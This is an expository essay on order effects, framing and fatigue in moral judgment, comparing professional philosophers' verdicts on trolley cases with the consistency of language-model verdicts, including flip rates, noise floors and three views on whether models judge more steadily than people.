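# Order effects and attention limits in human and language-model moral judgment

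## Moral verdicts on cases and the influences that should not move them

An order effect in moral judgment is a change in a verdict caused by the sequence in which cases, arguments or questions appear. Psychologists have documented such effects since the 1990s, mostly with short stories in which one person must die for five others to live. Limited attention is a related concern, because people who judge one case after another get tired and may judge worse. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral verdicts too. They do not tire, and a researcher can ask one the same question a thousand times. Philosophers and computer scientists have begun to test whether these models judge more consistently than people do.

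Ethicists test general principles against *case verdicts*, which are judgments that an act in a described situation is right, wrong, better or worse. These verdicts are the closest thing moral philosophy has to data. Nobody can check a principle such as "save as many lives as you can" against every situation it covers, so an ethicist finds a situation where the principle implies a definite verdict, asks whether that verdict is believable, and revises or abandons the principle if it is not.

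This procedure is usually called *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting case verdicts and general principles to each other until they cohere. John Rawls set it out in 1971, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls first restricts the verdicts to *considered judgments*, the ones a person makes under conditions that favour getting things right. The person should be able to reach the right decision (for example, by being reasonably well informed), be in a position to do so (not scared or upset), and want to do so (with nothing to gain or lose by the answer). Rawls also discards verdicts that people give with hesitation. An Encyclopedia.com article, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that judgments that are not stable over time should be discarded.

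The thinker then looks for principles that would account for the remaining verdicts. When a principle and a verdict conflict, she revises one or the other. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls described but did not endorse, she makes only small corrections to her verdicts. In the *wide* version, which is what most philosophers mean by the term, she also considers rival principles, arguments and background theories, and may change her mind about nearly anything.

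Joseph Raz objected to the filter, arguing that a method for describing our moral capacity should not begin by leaving out some of what that capacity produces. A hesitant judgment may well be rejected later, but hesitation alone is no reason to exclude it from the start. With or without the filter, the method assumes that a verdict responds to the case. It can correct a stray verdict if enough others conflict with it, but if one irrelevant influence shifts many verdicts the same way, the thinker will end up fitting her principles to that influence.

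### Switch and Push

The best-known example of the method is a puzzle about a runaway trolley, which Thomson (1985) took up from Philippa Foot in *The Trolley Problem*. In Foot's case, a trolley driver whose brakes have failed can either run down five track workmen or steer onto a spur and kill one. Everybody Thomson had asked said that he may steer. Everybody she had asked also said that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy young man, who has refused, to save five dying patients. Foot explained the difference by saying that killing one is worse than letting five die. This rules out the surgery but allows the driver to steer, because he would be killing the five, not just letting them die, if he kept straight on.

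Thomson then changed one detail. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. If the passer-by throws the switch, he kills one person, and if he leaves it alone, he kills nobody but lets five people die. Under Foot's principle, he may not throw it. Thomson felt that he may, and she rejected the principle because of that single verdict.

In the passer-by's case, now known as *Switch*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one person instead. In *Push*, there is no switch, but you can save the five by pushing a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which kills that person and stops the trolley. Most people approve of diverting the trolley, and most disapprove of pushing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*,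 replaced the trolley with a runaway boxcar and the heavy person with a hiker wearing a heavy backpack. Their participants rated each act from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

One proposed explanation for the difference is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Thomson's test for whether you are using a person is whether you could still have saved the five if the one had vanished just before you acted. You could in Switch, where an empty sidetrack works just as well, but not in Push, where nothing except the hiker would stop the boxcar. Thomson herself found the test too simple. If the sidetrack loops back to the main line, so that only the one person's body keeps the trolley from reaching the five, you need that person to save them, but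 she thought you may still turn the trolley.

The two cases also differ in ways that have less to do with means and ends. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) list physical contact, personal force, and the point at which the agent intervenes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore gave half of their participants a case called Drop in place of Push. In Drop, the victim is still used as a means, but the agent makes him fall through a trap door by pulling a lever instead of touching him.

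Thomson's argument against Foot's principle relies on the verdict on Switch, so if that verdict depends partly on what a person read just before, the argument does too.

### Kinds of distortion

An influence on a moral judgment is a distortion if it ought not to count. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe biasing factors as those "that we assume philosophers would not endorse as legitimate upon reflection". Few people would accept the order of the questions as a reason for condemning an act.

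Moral judgments can depend on the order of information within a case (harms before benefits, or the reverse) or on the order of the cases themselves. Wiegmann and colleagues study the second effect and report a clear example from Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, in which 94% of participants found it acceptable to divert the trolley when Switch came first, and 78% when it came after Push. Just under half approved of pushing in either order. Order also affects professional philosophers' judgments, about as much as those of other academics.

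A *framing effect* is a change in a verdict caused by wording that leaves the facts the same. In one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's scenarios, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. People tend to prefer a programme that is certain to save 200 when the options are described by how many people are saved, but a gamble with the same expected death toll when they are described by how many die.

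*Position bias* is a tendency to favor an option because of where it appears, regardless of its content. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options flipped a language model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous moral scenarios. When there are only two options, a flipped verdict means the model picked the same position both times. *Answer-format bias* is a related tendency to favor an answer because of the form of the reply, as when a judge leans toward "no" even when the question is reversed.

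*Fatigue* is a decline in judgment that comes from having already judged a lot. For example, an ethics committee member shows fatigue if she approves the thirtieth application of the day without question but would have queried it at nine in the morning.

That leaves *ordinary noise*, a change of verdict when nothing about the question has changed. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Haiku gave matching answers to identical prompts 97.5% of the time over four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time over two weeks, and a model labelled Luna did so only 85.6% of the time.

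Unlike the other influences, noise has no preferred direction, so it averages out over enough responses. An order effect does not average out if everyone sees the cases in the same order. If a thousand people all read Push before Switch, their average verdicts will be very precise but will still include the effect of that order.

### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats. A moral verdict can be a single token. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gives models two descriptions of wrongdoing, numbered 1 and 2, and asks them to reply with only the number of the morally worse one.

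A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 60% and "2" a probability of 40%. At temperature 1, it draws them in those proportions. At temperature 0.5, the split becomes 69 to 31, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "1" approaches 100%.

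Much of the noise in machine verdicts comes from random sampling. At temperature 1, two draws from a 60/40 split will disagree 48% of the time (twice 0.6 times 0.4), compared with 9.5% for a 95/5 split. A model may therefore look erratic on close cases and consistent on clear ones without any change in how it works. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the noise but not always all of it, because the computation on the provider's servers may vary slightly between runs. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on trimming duplicate text from prompts, includes a small check in which each of four models received identical prompts three times at temperature zero. Scores did not change on a retrieval task, but on a classification task they changed for three of ten examples with a Llama model and one of ten with GPT-5.1.

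The *context window* is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the earlier conversation. In an ordinary chat, the software sends the model the whole exchange again with each new message, so a verdict on Push is still in the context window, word for word, when the user asks about Switch. A *fresh session* is a model call that carries nothing over from earlier questions. People have no equivalent, because someone who has just judged Push cannot forget it when asked.

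Results can change depending on whether a model answers questions in one conversation or in separate ones. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about health care, tested 19 model configurations both ways. In a single conversation, 83% of the answers to an allocation question left the choice between two patients to chance, compared with 64% when each question stood alone. Scores on a question about responsibility for one's own behaviour also fell, from about 4.4 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. The study's main patterns held in both arrangements, but 19 points is a large shift to get from the surrounding conversation. A fresh session removes the previous case, but the order of the options and the wording of the question can still influence the answer.

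### Flip rate and noise floor

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which a judge's verdict changes when an irrelevant feature of the case changes. Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 cases, then rewords them without altering the facts and asks again, and 120 verdicts change. The flip rate is 12%, but the rewording did not cause all of those changes, because asking a second time changes some verdicts by itself. The *noise floor* is the share of verdicts that change when she repeats exactly the same question. If 80 of the 1,000 verdicts change on a plain repeat, the noise floor is 8%, and only about 4 percentage points of the flip rate are due to the rewording.

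A study without a baseline can report an effect that does not exist. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, 14.1% of the answers changed. The gap between the two figures is too small to tell from chance, but the first figure alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias. They used a paraphrase as the baseline because they wanted to know whether gender matters more than any other change of words. To test whether wording matters at all, the right baseline is repeating the question unchanged.

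Subtracting a model's agreement across rewordings from its agreement across repeats can mislead, though, when the model is inconsistent on repeats. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models that grade texts, giving each one the same request in two wordings and repeating each wording. On a task of rating summaries from 1 to 5, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating on every repeat and on 66.8% of the rewordings, a loss of 33 points. One configuration of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating on 63.0% of repeats and 62.8% of rewordings, a loss of 0.2 points. The DeepSeek loss is probably small because the model's ratings already varied so much that rewording could reduce agreement little further, not because the model is insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret any result where a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

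The way the noise floor is measured also matters. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Because the noise floor was 8.3%, they conclude that the edits did little beyond noise. But their floor counts a dilemma as unstable if any of three repeated runs differed, while the flip rate compares one new verdict with the model's usual one. Three runs have more chances to disagree than two. When three runs are not unanimous, they usually split two to one, so a randomly chosen pair would differ about two thirds of the time. A comparable floor would therefore be nearer 5.5%, and the trivial edits may have changed a few verdicts.

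Even when measured well, the flip rate is coarse. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model's probability of answering "yes" drops from 95% to 85%, its most likely answer stays the same, so the flip rate will usually miss the change. The flip rate also doesn't show the direction of changes. Ten verdicts that turn harsher and ten that turn milder count the same as twenty that all turn harsher, though only the second pattern would mislead someone who looks at the average.

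Order effects in people and models are also hard to compare because they are measured differently. Wiegmann and colleagues compare a person's rating of a case that came second with the average rating from other people who judged it on its own. Human order effects are therefore mostly differences between groups, whereas the same model can judge a case both ways in fresh sessions. A 16-point drop in a group's approval and a 14.3% flip rate in one model do not measure the same thing, because opposite changes within a group cancel out in the average, while a flip rate counts every change. *Do large language models rank moral values?* treats as unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than they affect people. It is also an open question whether models avoid the influences that sway human verdicts or are swayed by different ones.

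## Three views on whether language models judge cases more steadily than people

Few researchers doubt that order and wording can change people's verdicts, but they disagree about what happens when a language model judges instead. According to the *removal view*, models judge cases without order effects or fatigue. According to the *exchange view*, models replace the human distortions with others, some of them larger. Proponents of the *reasons view* question the assumption behind both that steadiness is in itself a merit in a person or a model, because some changes in verdict with order are responses to reasons.

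### The removal view

The simplest argument for the removal view is that every call to a model starts from the same stored parameters, so the ten-thousandth case of the day gets the same treatment as the first. A researcher with five cases can put them to the same model in all 120 possible orders by opening a fresh session for each order.

In 1952, long before language models, Roderick Firth proposed that a moral statement is one to which an *ideal observer* would react in a certain way, for example with approval. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the six features Firth gave this observer. It knows every non-moral fact, and it is *omnipercipient*, which means that it can picture all those facts and use them at the same time. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Omnipercipience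 is the most relevant feature to order effects. People read stories one after another, but an observer that considers every case at once has no first case, so its verdicts could not show an order effect.

A standard objection to Firth is that no human being fits his description of an ideal observer. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that software could come closer than a person can. They argue that people are "suboptimal moral judges" who often fail to apply principles they consciously hold. For example, most people think it wrong to restrict liberty with unnecessary quarantines. Yet outbreaks of plague in India and Zaire in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause more illness and death, did not. This is partly because people react more strongly to a rare large loss of life than to frequent small ones.

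Giubilini and Savulescu propose an *artificial moral advisor* that takes its principles from the user. If a user says she cares about farm animals, the program gathers facts about nearby restaurants and recommends the best match. Sometimes the advice will be unwelcome. A user who asks for strictly utilitarian advice may be told to give away most of her income. She can then raise her standards, settle for giving a third, or decide that she is not a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a strength because the surprise pushes her toward reflective equilibrium.

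They call the advisor consistent if it returns the same output whenever it is given the same moral criteria, the same relevant facts and the same kind of request. A program that ranks restaurants by a stated rule meets this definition almost automatically, but a language model doesn't, because it computes its verdict from parameters fitted to text. Whether it gives the same verdict twice has to be measured. The definition also leaves out the harder question of whether the verdict stays the same when the wording changes.

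The advisor may also pick up order effects from the user before it gives any advice. Many people have no moral theory to type in, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the program could ask the user what she finds appropriate in various circumstances and work out her rules from the answers. If her verdicts on these cases would have been different had Push come before Switch, the program will keep applying rules that depend on the order of its questions for as long as she uses it. Asking her again some months later, in a different order, would at least expose the problem.

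Later authors contrast AI with human bias more directly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want artificial intelligence to help people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgment, and they use kidney allocation as a test case. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) predicts that a superintelligent system, one that outperforms every human at cognitive tasks, would probably surpass people in moral capacities too. It lists framing effects among human weaknesses and expects such a system to check its own consistency in real time. But nobody has built such a system, and the paper is comparing an idealised machine with real people.

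Some recent work proposes that models carry out reflective equilibrium, or part of it. Rawls devised the method for judges whose verdicts show "irregularities and distortions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) uses the wide version as a framework for aligning models with human values. Its version of Rawls's filter removes judgments that come from haste, duress, self-interest or cognitive error. A model passes much of this filter because it is not hurried and gains nothing from its answer. It may still make cognitive errors, which are the subject of the dispute.

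In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) bases a general argument on models' lack of personal interests. Rawls asked people to choose principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Real people cannot forget who they are, but a model has no wealth or childhood to forget, and its training text contains the arguments of rich and poor, conservative and progressive. Neuman calls this standpoint a "view from everywhere". He thinks models could support "a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium" by comparing principles, generating counterexamples and finding judgments that do not fit together.

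*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents algorithms that treat the search for equilibrium as an optimisation problem, looking for the set of answers that best support one another. It reports a link between this kind of coherence and greater accuracy and truthfulness. However, a set of verdicts can fit together and still be wrong, which is a familiar objection to coherence. Human philosophers have some protection against a single stray verdict because, as Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, they typically give intuitions about cases substantial but finite weight, so other considerations, such as the simplicity of a principle, can override one. Such weighting gives little protection, in models or in people seeking reflective equilibrium, against a distortion that most of the verdicts share.

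*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay by the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), draws the boldest practical conclusion. It argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided the systems revise their values in response to moral argument. One of its conditions is coherence, but it concedes that current systems lack consistent and stable preferences and that human preferences are far more rooted. It therefore defends the removal view as a forecast but not as a description of current models.

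### The exchange view

*Can AI do philosophy?*, from the research group Forethought, offers several reasons for optimism, including that whatever allows people to know things about philosophy can plausibly be mimicked. Someone who holds the exchange view can start from the same premise and argue that a system that imitates human judgment closely enough to pick up its insights will probably pick up its errors as well.

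Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a huge body of human text. In *post-training*, developers adjust it further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Bias can enter at either stage. Neuman, whose work also informs this view, notes that literate and affluent people produce and preserve more text than others, and that outsiders may have written the descriptions of marginalised groups. He describes a system trained to win raters' approval as "aligned with that procedure, not necessarily with justice". Post-training may also favour a calm institutional tone that acknowledges every side and recommends compromise, which readers may mistake for wisdom when it only hides a disagreement.

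Several research groups make similar arguments based on experiments. The psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder argue that models amplify biases people already show in moral decisions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who ran the Reddit study, describe model verdicts as fragile. Other groups focus on position bias and answer-format bias.

Neuman suggests separating inherited biases from acquired ones by testing the same model before and after post-training. If a tendency is already strong in the *base model*, which has only been through pretraining, it probably came from the pretraining text. If it appears or grows sharply afterwards, it more likely came from the raters or the developers' own principles. He also proposes replacing familiar social groups with invented ones, called Orins, Belans and Taves, and giving each a population, an income and a level of health. If a model's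 decisions change only when the familiar names return, it is responding to the names. Neuman presents these tests as a research programme, and their value will depend on the results.

Supporters of the exchange view can also appeal to scale. People's errors vary, so some of them cancel when many people judge. Everyone who consults the same model consults the same parameters, so a small bias affects every answer it gives. Neuman makes the related point that human judgments form clusters around incompatible values, and a single moderate answer conceals these clusters. The argument from scale is weaker for order effects, though, because these don't cancel among people either if everyone reads the cases in the same order.

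The evidence so far does not fit the question well. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 45 addressed the influence of a scenario's wording and presentation, and 28 assessed whether verdicts were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated queries. Fifty-two compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. These comparisons can hardly separate the views, because a model that copied a human order effect exactly would match the human standard exactly. Snoswell and colleagues also found that almost every paper gave the model a scenario with the morally relevant features already picked out. A model that is steady on such cases could still be unsteady on a real file, where it would have to find those features itself.

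### The reasons view

The two views above treat a verdict that moves with order as a verdict that has gone wrong. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, challenge that assumption. Their target is an argument common in experimental philosophy, the branch that tests philosophers' claims with experiments:

1. If order systematically affects a kind of judgment, that kind of judgment is unreliable.
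2. Order systematically affects intuitive judgments about thought experiments.
3. Therefore, those judgments are unreliable.

Horne and Livengood say the argument conflates two kinds of order effect. An *updating effect* appears when researchers collect a verdict after each case, so the people they compare have seen different cases when they answer. A *genuine ordering effect* appears when everyone has seen all the cases before answering and the order still affects their verdicts.

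If the argument is about updating effects, its second premise has good support but its first is false. It is not irrational to judge a case differently because an earlier one taught you something. Lanteri and colleagues found an effect of this type: people approved less of diverting the trolley when Switch came after Push. Reading Push may have led them to notice that saving the greater number does not settle every case, and to wonder whether it settles Switch. Horne and Livengood claim only that an updating effect alone gives no reason to think such judgments unreliable, not that the judgments are reliable.

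Their account of the learning draws on research into analogy, in which a reader extracts the structure of one story and applies it to the next. Horne and colleagues tested whether a case can teach in this way. Participants rated their agreement with a moral belief, mixed in with other controversial beliefs. They then read the case of the surgeon who could cut up one patient to save five, hidden among other dilemmas, and rated the belief again. The scale was labeled only at its ends, which made it hard to reproduce the first rating from memory. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Stable Moral Belief Updating* (2015) reports that the one case changed participants' belief and that the change was stable.

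Horne and Livengood note that when stories are long and people have to retrieve the first from long-term memory, superficial resemblance influences them more than shared structure does. A doctor who recalls last year's case because the patient had the same job learns nothing relevant from it. The learning defence is easier to make for the trolley experiments, where people read short vignettes one straight after another, than for cases outside the laboratory.

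If the argument is about genuine ordering effects, Horne and Livengood think its second premise has only weak support. The first premise would also discredit too much, since perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning are all sensitive to order in the relevant sense, and nobody stops trusting eyesight for that reason. The studies they cite include taste tests, judgments of duration and jurors' responses to witnesses. But a critic of case judgments can say that whether order effects are disqualifying depends on their size and frequency, which can differ between eyesight and trolley cases.

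The learning defence also has a limit. Suppose a reader is 50% confident that killing one person to save five is always permissible. Pushing the hiker seems wrong to her, a reaction she considers four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Diverting the trolley seems fine, a reaction she considers one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her confidence in the claim would be 20% after Push alone and 60% after Switch alone. After both, in either order, it would be about 27%, because her odds are 1 × 1/4 × 3/2, or 3 to 8, and the order of multiplication does not matter.

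Two readers who reason perfectly but see the cases in different orders could be 40 points apart halfway through, but they should agree by the end. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, treats this *order independence* as an implication of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A second implication is *prior sufficiency*, which means that a person's latest opinion should already reflect everything she has learned from past evidence. A difference that remains once everyone has seen every case therefore needs an explanation other than ordinary learning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found such a difference when they asked philosophers about the Doctrine of the Double Effect after both cases, and the answers depended on which case had come first. Most of those philosophers presumably had little left to learn from Push and Switch.

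One way around the limit applies when the order is itself evidence. A child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl learns something different from a child who sees the scowl first, and Horne and Livengood ask whether the child has seen two things or one. Order can be evidence about moods, but the order in which a questionnaire prints two trolley cases is not comparable evidence.

The other way is to deny that the reader's evidence is certain. For uncertain evidence, philosophers use *Jeffrey conditionalization*. If *e* is the evidence and *p* the claim, it sets

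new confidence in *p* = (old confidence in *p* given *e*) × (new confidence in *e*) + (old confidence in *p* given not-*e*) × (new confidence in not-*e*).

Under this rule, the order in which someone considers two cases can affect her final confidence in each. Suppose a reader thinks Switch and Push are probably either both permissible or both impermissible. She gives 40% to both being permissible, 40% to neither, and 10% to each mixed combination. Thinking about Switch always leaves her 80% confident that it is permissible, and thinking about Push always leaves her at 50%. If she takes Push first, she ends at 80% for Switch and 68% for Push. If she takes Switch first, she ends at 72% for Switch and 50% for Push. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) likewise traces order effects to a respondent's belief that two questions are correlated. The example does not fully justify her final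 judgments, however. If thinking about Switch gave her reason to put Push at 68%, it is odd that thinking about Push should return her to 50%, as though she had never thought about Switch.

The same reasoning applies to models. When a model judges Switch in a conversation that already contains Push, a change in its verdict could reflect a sensible comparison of the two. Using a fresh session prevents the change, but it also prevents the comparison, and reflective equilibrium depends on comparing cases. The reasons view does not justify position bias, though, because the order in which options are printed gives no information about their merits. Researchers can also check a model for genuine ordering effects more easily than they can check a person, by giving it all the cases before asking for any verdict, then reversing their order in a fresh session and asking again.

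### Where the views part

The removal view matters in practice only if the human effects are large and persist despite reflection or advanced training in ethics. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing influenced both groups, and the philosophers were not significantly less affected. When the effects were considered individually, however, only one was significant among philosophers on a strict criterion. The results can therefore be used to support either the view that philosophers' judgment is unreliable or the view that it is mostly sound.

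The size of the model effects is just as contested. To support the exchange view, an experiment has to show that a model's judgments shift by more than the noise floor and by about as much as people's do, preferably on the same cases. The removal view is consistent with small shifts in models if people shift a lot. Results for one model may also not hold for its successor, whereas a human effect found in the 1990s can reasonably be expected to appear again.

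People tire during long work, and whether tiredness distorts their moral verdicts or only slows them down is an empirical question. A possible counterpart in models is *long-context degradation*, a loss of accuracy or consistency as the text a model must use grows longer. An ethics committee using a model could avoid it by giving each of thirty short applications its own session. Separate sessions don't help with a single application of three hundred pages, where the consent form on page 12 may conflict with the protocol on page 260.

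Finally, the views differ over whether "the machine judge" is a single answer or a procedure that combines many. Many experiments that favour the exchange view look at single answers, because most users ask once and read the reply. The removal view is most plausible for a procedure that puts a case to the model many times, in every order and several wordings, and combines the answers. The same model could look unsteady when asked once and steady under this procedure. Combining answers cannot remove a bias that every version of the question shares. On the reasons view, it can also mix verdicts the model gave after one case with verdicts it gave after five, which rest on different information. A model asked twelve times is better compared with twelve committee members who each read the files in a different order than with one tired member.

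## How case order and wording move professional philosophers

Professional philosophers should be harder to sway than most people by the order in which a questionnaire presents Switch and Push. Many have taught the trolley cases for years, and much of their training consists of asking whether two cases differ in any way that matters.

### The 2012 study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, varied the order of paired cases they gave to philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Order affected all three groups to a similar degree. Besides the trolley cases, some pairs concerned *moral luck*, the puzzle of whether people deserve more blame when their conduct happens to turn out badly. In one such pair, one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. Other pairs contrasted a harmful act with a failure to help, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning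 person and not offering him one.

Among philosophers, 54% gave the two trolley acts the same rating when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for people outside universities. For the 91 respondents with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialization or competence in ethics, they were 50% and 75%.

People are more likely to rate Push and Switch equally when they see Push first, because they then judge Switch more harshly. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) describes how people who begin with Push condemn it and then condemn flipping the switch about as strongly, while people who begin with Switch accept it but don't then accept pushing.

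At the end of the questionnaire, participants answered a general question about killing as a means and killing as a side effect, which showed whether they endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed it if they had read Switch before Push, but only 46% if they had read Push first. The share was 70% when the moral luck pair was also in an order that encouraged people to tell the cases apart, and 28% when both pairs were in an order that encouraged equal ratings. Among ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

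Schwitzgebel thinks that some philosophers reached their verdicts partly because of the order of the cases and then chose a principle to justify those verdicts. Jeremy Pierce objected that this treats proper method as a fallacy, because a philosopher who starts from particular cases is supposed to look for the principle underneath them. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way may be true, but if endorsement of it changes with influences the philosopher would disown, the verdicts don't come from a stable commitment to it. Pierce fairly describes reflective equilibrium, so the result is awkward for that method.

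### The 2015 study

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy (94% of them PhDs) and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, from American university departments they had not contacted before. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on the seven-point scale, where 4 means "neither good nor bad". The researchers used runaway boxcars so that philosophers would recognise the trolley problem at once and could guess which case was coming next.

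Half of the participants were in a *reflection condition*. They were asked to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it, and they had to wait 15 seconds after each case before answering. The table gives the average badness ratings for philosophers and non-philosophers combined.

| Case | Read first | Read second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
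| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Ratings of Switch shifted a full point with case order, from the good side of the midpoint to just past it on the bad side. Ratings of Push and Drop shifted less, and in the opposite direction. Participants rated Push and Switch the same 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

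Participants in the reflection condition took about twice as long as the others (a median of 98 seconds on the first case, against 49), rated Push and Drop more harshly, and gave equal ratings less often (39% of the time, against 54%). They seem to have taken the instruction seriously, and thinking longer led them to distinguish more between the cases. But reflection did not detectably reduce the influence of order, for philosophers or for anyone else.

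Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no significant difference between philosophers and non-philosophers in the size of the order effect. Overall, putting Push first multiplied the odds of equal ratings by about 2.6. Given how the researchers coded their variables, their power calculation implies a 95% chance of detecting a difference as large as an odds ratio of 1.7 for philosophers and 3.9 for everyone else. They would very probably have noticed if philosophers showed no order effect, but they could easily have missed a modestly smaller one. There was a trend toward a smaller effect among philosophers on this measure (p = .08), whereas in 2012 the overall trend was toward a larger one.

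### Specialists and people with stable opinions

Case order affected professors who specialise in ethics no less than other philosophers, even though ethicists have more claim to expertise about trolley cases. When Switch came first, 26% of the ethicists rated the two acts alike, compared with 56% when Push or Drop came first. Among the other philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%.

The data indicate that ethicists are not exempt from order effects. Specialists in ethics shifted by 30 points depending on case order (p = .004), and the 91 ethics PhDs in the 2012 sample had shifted by 25 points. But the data do not establish that specialising in ethics makes people more suggestible. The 30-point shift has a margin of error of about 18 points either way because the comparison included only 99 specialists, roughly 50 for each order. The difference between specialists and other philosophers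 just missed significance (p = .06), and it was one of eleven such comparisons that Schwitzgebel and Cushman charted, all of which they advise treating with caution.

The same caution applies to the other subgroups. Among the philosophers, 77% said they knew both the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect, and the trends were again toward larger effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit they were surprised, and still doubt that Thomson would rate Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other. Perhaps she wouldn't, but a few dozen philosophers of her standing would hardly be noticeable in a sample of this kind.

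### "Saved" and "die"

After the trolley cases, participants chose between a cautious and a risky programme in two scenarios: the disease scenario, with 800 lives at stake, and a nuclear meltdown, with 600. In the disease scenario, the risky programme had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. Each participant read one scenario in the "saved" wording and the other in the "die" wording.

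Philosophers picked the risky programme 32% of the time under the "saved" wording and 79% of the time under the "die" wording. Non-philosophers went from 43% to 83%. These figures come from the first disaster case each participant read, so earlier disaster cases could not have influenced the answers. The effect was no smaller in the reflection condition, where the instructions told people to think about other ways of describing the case. Philosophers who called themselves experts on framing effects were no less affected by the wording, but they made up only 13% of the philosophers, or about 30 people for each wording.

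One defence is that the two descriptions differ in meaning. David Mandel argues that people may naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the cautious programme really is more attractive under the first description, and switching is rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts should know that the numbers are meant exactly. They also point to the second disaster, which each participant read in the opposite wording. If participants were responding only to what the words mean, wording should have had the same influence there as in the first disaster. Instead, their choices moved toward those of people who had started with the other wording, as though they were trying to match their own earlier answers. This reply is good but not conclusive, because someone could read the words as Mandel suggests and also like to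 be consistent.

### The effect that did not replicate

The most worrying result of 2012, that case order changed philosophers' endorsement of a general principle, did not reappear in 2015. That year, 59% of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 62% of those who had read Push or Drop first. This difference is well within chance and runs opposite to the prediction. Its confidence interval extends from 12 points in the wrong direction to 6 points in the predicted one, so it excludes the 16-point difference found in 2012.

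The experiments differed, however. The 2015 questionnaire put the disaster scenarios between the trolley cases and the question about principles, left out the moral luck and action-omission pairs, replaced Push with Drop for half of the participants, and asked half to reflect. Some of the philosophers had also read about the earlier research. Only 66 were unfamiliar with that research and in conditions close to the original. Of these, 22 of 40 in one order and 14 of 26 in the other endorsed the doctrine. These proportions are almost equal, but with so few people the interval for the difference runs from 26 points one way to 23 the other and includes the original result. Schwitzgebel and Cushman conclude that such effects depend heavily on context.

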